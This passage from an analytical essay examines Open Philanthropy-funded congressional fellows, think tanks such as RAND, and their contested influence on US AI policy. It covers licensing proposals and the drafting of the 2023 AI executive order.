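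These placements were striking for a programme with a few dozen fellows at most. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices, which fits the matching process described above. The pattern could have arisen without anyone planning it, because fellows who want to work on AI will naturally look for the offices that are writing AI bills, and those offices have the most reason to want them.

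The offices gave varying accounts of the work:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said that the fellow always worked under senior aides, and that the senator decided policy.
- Young's office said that its fellow worked on biosecurity, mainly for a national commission on biotechnology, and had little to do with AI policy.
- A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that includes some AI research provisions.
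- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own AI priorities.
- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that the senator made his own decisions.

Rounds's office did not answer. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show his fellow and Heinrich's in the room with senators and technology executives.

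These replies address only who had the final say, which was never really in doubt. A junior aide can shape a bill without having the final say, by choosing which experts to call or by writing the first draft. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its programme page that congressional fellows would draft legislation and educate members. Fellows therefore probably influenced the text of bills, but no public record shows which provisions, if any, a fellow wrote.

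### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests or draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress.

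Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows. Its donors and staff had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company was paying the fellows. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policy goals. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had a policy of refusing money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

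Stretton's point about policy interests is harder to answer, because it does not depend on anyone making money. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship was meant to enlarge the community working where US policy met its own "longtermism-motivated work", meaning work aimed at the far future. It plainly had views about what mattered, even though it had no list of bills to pass. But Stretton's rule, applied strictly, would also end many other fellowships. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for example, pays for fellows in health policy, and a health foundation can hardly be neutral on that subject. Both Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to similar programmes in their defence. Horizon was therefore following an accepted practice, but the practice may be a bad one, and few of the other funders had a programme officer on the board of a company that new laws would regulate.

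David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more narrowly that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI companies. He wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a separate foundation.

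The charge does not fit the first class, because the fellowship carried Open Philanthropy's name and Open Philanthropy listed the fellows and their hosts online. It fits the following year better. Levine stressed that the two organisations were separate. When Politico asked how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million, he would not give a figure, saying that the number was "in flux" because some fellows might extend their terms. Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. But Good Ventures had paid Horizon $11.8 million by the end of 2022, a sum that did not depend on whether fellows extended their terms. Levine may have thought the question was only about the fellows' costs. Even so, readers of the October 2023 article would have thought the programme had received $3 million, when it had received nearly $15 million.

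Setting up a separate nonprofit was reasonable because a fellowship that hopes to attract many donors cannot easily belong to one of them. But separation on paper made it more important to publish the funding amounts. A senator's office that accepts a Horizon fellow should be able to learn who funded Horizon without waiting for a tax return.

### Did the programme select for belief?

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither organisation screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Levine added that even in the first round Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...".

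The 2021 application texts are hard to reconcile with this. Open Philanthropy listed three main things it was looking for besides seniority, and the first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". According to Open Philanthropy's answers to questions that August, applicants also had to write a statement explaining how their interests and plans aligned with its goals for the effects of technology on society. Even if Zwetsloot's team read every application without Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer, it used criteria that Open Philanthropy had published under its own name.

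The wording softened in 2022. By then Open Philanthropy was seeking people with an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or with relevant experience or expertise, so an applicant could qualify without sharing the funder's priorities. But in a document Politico found, last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy still offered to consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 the phrase about shared interests was absent from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

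So the denial is plausible for Horizon in 2023 but misleading about how the programme began. An applicant who thought catastrophic risk was science fiction would have struggled to write the statement of motivation. Defenders of the programme could reply that an applicant might share an interest in catastrophic risk without believing that catastrophe was likely, so a sceptic could in principle have passed.

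The first class was more varied than the criteria might suggest. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, three of the 15 fellows had worked at research centres concerned with extreme or long-term risks: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute. But Krystal Jackson, who went to CSET, had organised for Data for Black Lives and worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. Michael Yang, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Critics accused the network of neglecting present-day harms such as bias and unfairness. The reviewers evidently did not treat alignment as a strict test of belief, but nobody outside the programme can tell how often alignment decided who got in without seeing the rejected applications.

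## The 2023 dispute over influence on AI rules

In Politico's October 2023 report on the Horizon fellows, critics also said that Open Philanthropy's network was steering Congress towards the wrong risks, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect the leading AI companies. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI.

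Claims like these are easy to overstate, because officials tend to seek advice from people who already agree with them. A researcher who testifies before a Senate committee has access, but a senator who then proposes what the researcher recommended might have proposed it anyway. Showing that the advice changed a decision requires evidence of what officials would have done without it, and the reporting from 2023 contains little of that.

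### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Politico reported that critics feared a focus on long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms" (quoted in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the network's preoccupation with speculative harms had little to do with the harm AI was already doing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked what the predictions of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were to come true.

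The network raised catastrophic risk with Congress. Matsakis reported in October 2023 that some of the new think tanks linked to effective altruism wanted limits on the development of advanced models. On 19 September 2023, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on advanced technologies and national security. The three witnesses were Jeff Alstott of RAND, Dewey Murdick of CSET, and Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (U.S. Senate, 2023). Open Philanthropy had funded RAND and CSET, and Allen's think tank had hosted one of Open Philanthropy's first fellows. No witness came from a group that works mainly on bias or privacy, though the subject of the hearing may explain that.

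Venkatasubramanian's question was a fair one to put to Alstott. In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could already help non-state groups plan and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He cited no study for this. In January 2024, RAND's own Christopher Mouton and colleagues published an experiment in which some teams planned such attacks with the help of language models and others without it. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The result applies only to the models of 2023, but Alstott's claim was about those same models.

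It is much harder to show that this attention came at the expense of present harms. At a House Science Committee hearing on 22 June 2023, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with misinformation and discrimination and mentioned existential risk last, as something that "some have even posited". Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic ethics then at Harvard, told members that a faulty algorithm had kept people of colour off kidney transplant lists. She said that AI was very far from the scenarios in the Terminator films and that Congress should concentrate on the harms of current technology. Several members asked her about bias. All this is in the hearing record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

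Venkatasubramanian also had access to lawmakers. He testified to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023 alongside RAND's Jason Matheny and the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to the U.S. Senate (2023) witness list. Matheny was known for work on catastrophic risk, and the other two for work on civil rights and present harms.

RAND could also point to its research on present harms. Some of the best evidence of that research is a September 2024 letter from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz complained about RAND's government contracts from 2021 and 2022 for research on misinformation, and about a 2024 RAND paper on the spread of false information by generative AI. He regarded this work as support for censorship, but it addressed misinformation, one of the present harms that the network was accused of neglecting.

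Open Philanthropy had less need to deny the charge, because it had never hidden its priorities. It had funded work on catastrophic risk because it thought others were neglecting the subject. Its defence has to be that Congress can deal with more than one problem at a time. That is true in principle, but Congress has limited time for hearings and legislation, and a senator with one aide for AI has to decide what the aide works on.

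There were other reasons why Congress passed no strong rules on present harms. A broad federal privacy bill had already stalled in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year, according to Lazzaro. That total covered all their lobbying subjects, so it is not directly comparable with Open Philanthropy's grants, but it does show that rules on data and bias had rich opponents. The network had access, and some lawmakers shared its concerns. To show that it diverted Congress, the critics would need to identify a bill on bias or privacy that lawmakers dropped in favour of work on catastrophic risks, and the reporting has not revealed one.

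### Who would gain from licensing

Under a licensing system, companies would need government permission to build or release the most capable AI models. Sam Altman supported the idea before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (CNAS, 2023). Plans discussed at a later subcommittee hearing included licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing by independent third parties and a new government body, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee and whose office had the Horizon fellow from OpenAI, championed licensing.

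Raji objected that only a few companies could cope with such a system. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she told Politico, in a passage reprinted by The New American, a conservative magazine. As in other industries, an applicant has to pay for tests, security measures and lawyers. Much of that costs a small developer about as much as a large one, which can spread the cost over far more sales. Because Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, critics suspected that its network favoured licensing to benefit those companies.

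Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that such rules would burden those companies most. He had a point, because the proposals targeted models that hardly anyone could afford to build, and an ordinary start-up would not have come close to needing a licence. Alstott suggested a threshold several times larger than any AI system at the time, and Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist, told the House hearing that the most advanced models already cost more than $100 million to train.

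A company trying to overtake OpenAI would have needed a license, whereas OpenAI had reached its position without having to apply for one. Levine and Raji could therefore both be right, because licensing might cost the leaders the most money and still make them harder to catch. It might also have been especially hard on developers who publish their models for anyone to download. They cannot withdraw a model once it is public, so a cautious regulator would have the most reason to refuse them a license. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sold access to their models without publishing them.

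Moskovitz said that any return on his Anthropic stake would go to philanthropy, which addresses the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself. It does not meet this objection, because a rule can shelter a company from competition whoever receives the profits. Better evidence for the defence is that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing. If the network had been working for its friends in industry, one would expect it to follow Anthropic, the company it was closest to, rather than Altman.

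The clearest link between the network and licensing was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants. In 2020 he had no concrete list of policies to back, but in April 2023 he published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which proposed that developers should need a licence for frontier models, the most capable ones. Critics were right that the man who chose the grants favoured licensing, but his proposal does not show that he wanted it to benefit Anthropic.

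Matheny took a different line in public. His written statement for the June hearing, published as Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention licensing, and neither did his answers on the day. He recommended five things:

- research into ways of testing AI systems and making them keep to a set of values, and into controls built into AI chips;
- prizes for work on AI safety and security;
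- risk assessments before developers train very large models, and safety tests before they release them;
- enough money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to continue its work on AI risk;
- compulsory reports on large computing clusters, training runs and models, together with customer checks and security terms in federal contracts.

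Some of these proposals could have had some of the same effects as a licence. Matheny suggested requiring any cloud provider with a federal contract to impose safety testing on all its customers, including those with no government business. He compared this to the rules on human research subjects, which spread from federally funded projects to their partners. A developer that refused the tests would have lost access to most of the large American clouds. The chip controls would have gone further, since Matheny wanted them to prevent the development of large models that lacked safeguards.

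The other speakers at the hearing were wary of licensing. Lofgren found the idea "very daunting" and leaned towards registration, which would let the government track developers without approving each one. Chowdhury warned that onerous licensing would stop students from experimenting. Murdick discussed what licensing would require of federal agencies but did not recommend it.

In September Alstott asked for an independent assessment of each frontier model, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and said that the government could hold back models that failed. This came closer to licensing, although he did not use the word either. The aviation agency licenses commercial launches, so in practice he was describing a licence. Both men told Congress that they spoke for themselves and not for RAND or its funders.

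Muehlhauser, Altman and Blumenthal all favoured licensing, and RAND staff regularly attended policy discussions. But Congress enacted no licensing law during this period, so there is none to attribute to the network's influence. Even Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

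### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The evidence is stronger for the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In mid-December, Politico reported on a recording of an internal RAND meeting held days before the signing. In the recording, Matheny told staff that RAND had helped with the order. Politico also reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers the safety and security of AI. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz included both accounts in his 2024 letter. RAND has since denied that Matheny himself helped write the order.

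RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday defended the work as part of RAND's normal job of doing research and sharing it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An AI researcher whom Politico did not name disagreed. The researcher argued that helping officials to draft their own priorities would have been technical assistance, but that recommending key provisions in the first place made RAND an "influence operation", in a remark quoted by Liberty Nation. The phrase is loaded, but the distinction is important, and it depends on whether the White House had already decided to make companies report on their models when RAND began to help.

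In his letter, Cruz cites the text of the order as proof, claiming that it "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. Section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), does not support this claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who train powerful models | Owners report the clusters; planned rules on cloud customers cover only foreign ones | Partial |
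| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protection they use | Partial |
| Independent assessors review each frontier model, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own safety tests | Weak |
| Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent | None |
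| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers and orders; federally funded researchers must buy from those that follow it | Partial |
| Sellers screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with the same condition on federal funding | Partial |

The order covered five of Alstott's six subjects but adopted none of his recommendations in full. It generally required companies to tell the government what they were doing, whereas Alstott wanted the government to set requirements. The order left out his most intrusive idea, the power to hold back a model, although it asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that could help make weapons.

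Alstott and the White House both used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for models, as Matheny had in June. Such a precise match suggests a common source, which may well have been RAND. But for computing clusters, the White House chose a much higher threshold than either man had suggested. Matheny had suggested more than 1,000 AI chips and Alstott more than 10,000. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the best chips of 2023, depending on the number format. So White House staff were not simply copying RAND's proposals, at least by the end.

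The comparison is harder to interpret because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when work on it was probably well advanced. If he was already helping with the drafts, his testimony may reflect what the White House was planning as much as the order reflects his advice. He and Matheny had both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, and RAND runs four research centres for the federal government, so White House officials would have known to consult them even without Open Philanthropy's gifts.

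The gifts may still have mattered, because Matheny used part of the April money for research to inform policymakers on emerging technology. The published accounts do not show which of RAND's funders paid for the hours spent on the order. Most of the order was outside section 4, and it had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Those sections are evidence against the view that RAND's involvement pushed present harms aside.

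RAND had access, and it says some provisions began as its recommendations. It probably changed the order's wording and some technical details. It is unknown whether, without RAND's involvement, Biden would have required companies to report on their largest models. The White House was already moving in that direction, having obtained voluntary promises on safety testing from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in July 2023. Early drafts of section 4, with dates and authors, could settle this.

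Whatever RAND achieved did not last long. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) reported to Congress.

### The reaction in Congress

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party and including Rep. Valerie Foushee, wrote to the director of NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, which was preparing to fund outside research. They complained that findings in AI safety "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from expert criticism, and pointed to disagreement within the field about its scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to award the money openly and on scientific merit, and asked for a briefing on how it would do so (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

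Neither Foushee's account of the letter nor Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* mentions RAND. The connection comes from Politico, which reported that the lawmakers were particularly worried about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND. VentureBeat repeated this in an article reposted as Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million for its AI*. Politico may have learned it from the lawmakers or their aides, but the published quotations criticise a whole field of research and NIST's way of choosing whom to fund, and they would apply equally to many other groups. NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and said it would respond through the appropriate channels, according to a Wired report reposted by AIPressRoom.

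The letter is also evidence about the fellowships' influence. The Science Committee's leaders publicly doubted the quality of AI safety research even though the committee was among the bodies where Politico had found current or former Horizon fellows. Matheny had also testified there six months earlier, in June, and asked for more money for NIST.

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, seven weeks before a presidential election, and his letter is much more partisan. He presented the executive order as a plan to control speech. Most of section 4 of the order concerns security, testing and weapons, although it also includes plans for labelling AI-generated content. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

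Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its role in drafting the order and to name everyone there who had worked on it or advised the government about it before publication. He also asked which people at RAND had been paid by another organisation for their work there since January 2021, and gave Matheny until 27 September to reply. These questions were better than his argument, because full answers would show who wrote each part of the order and whether outside money supported any of them.
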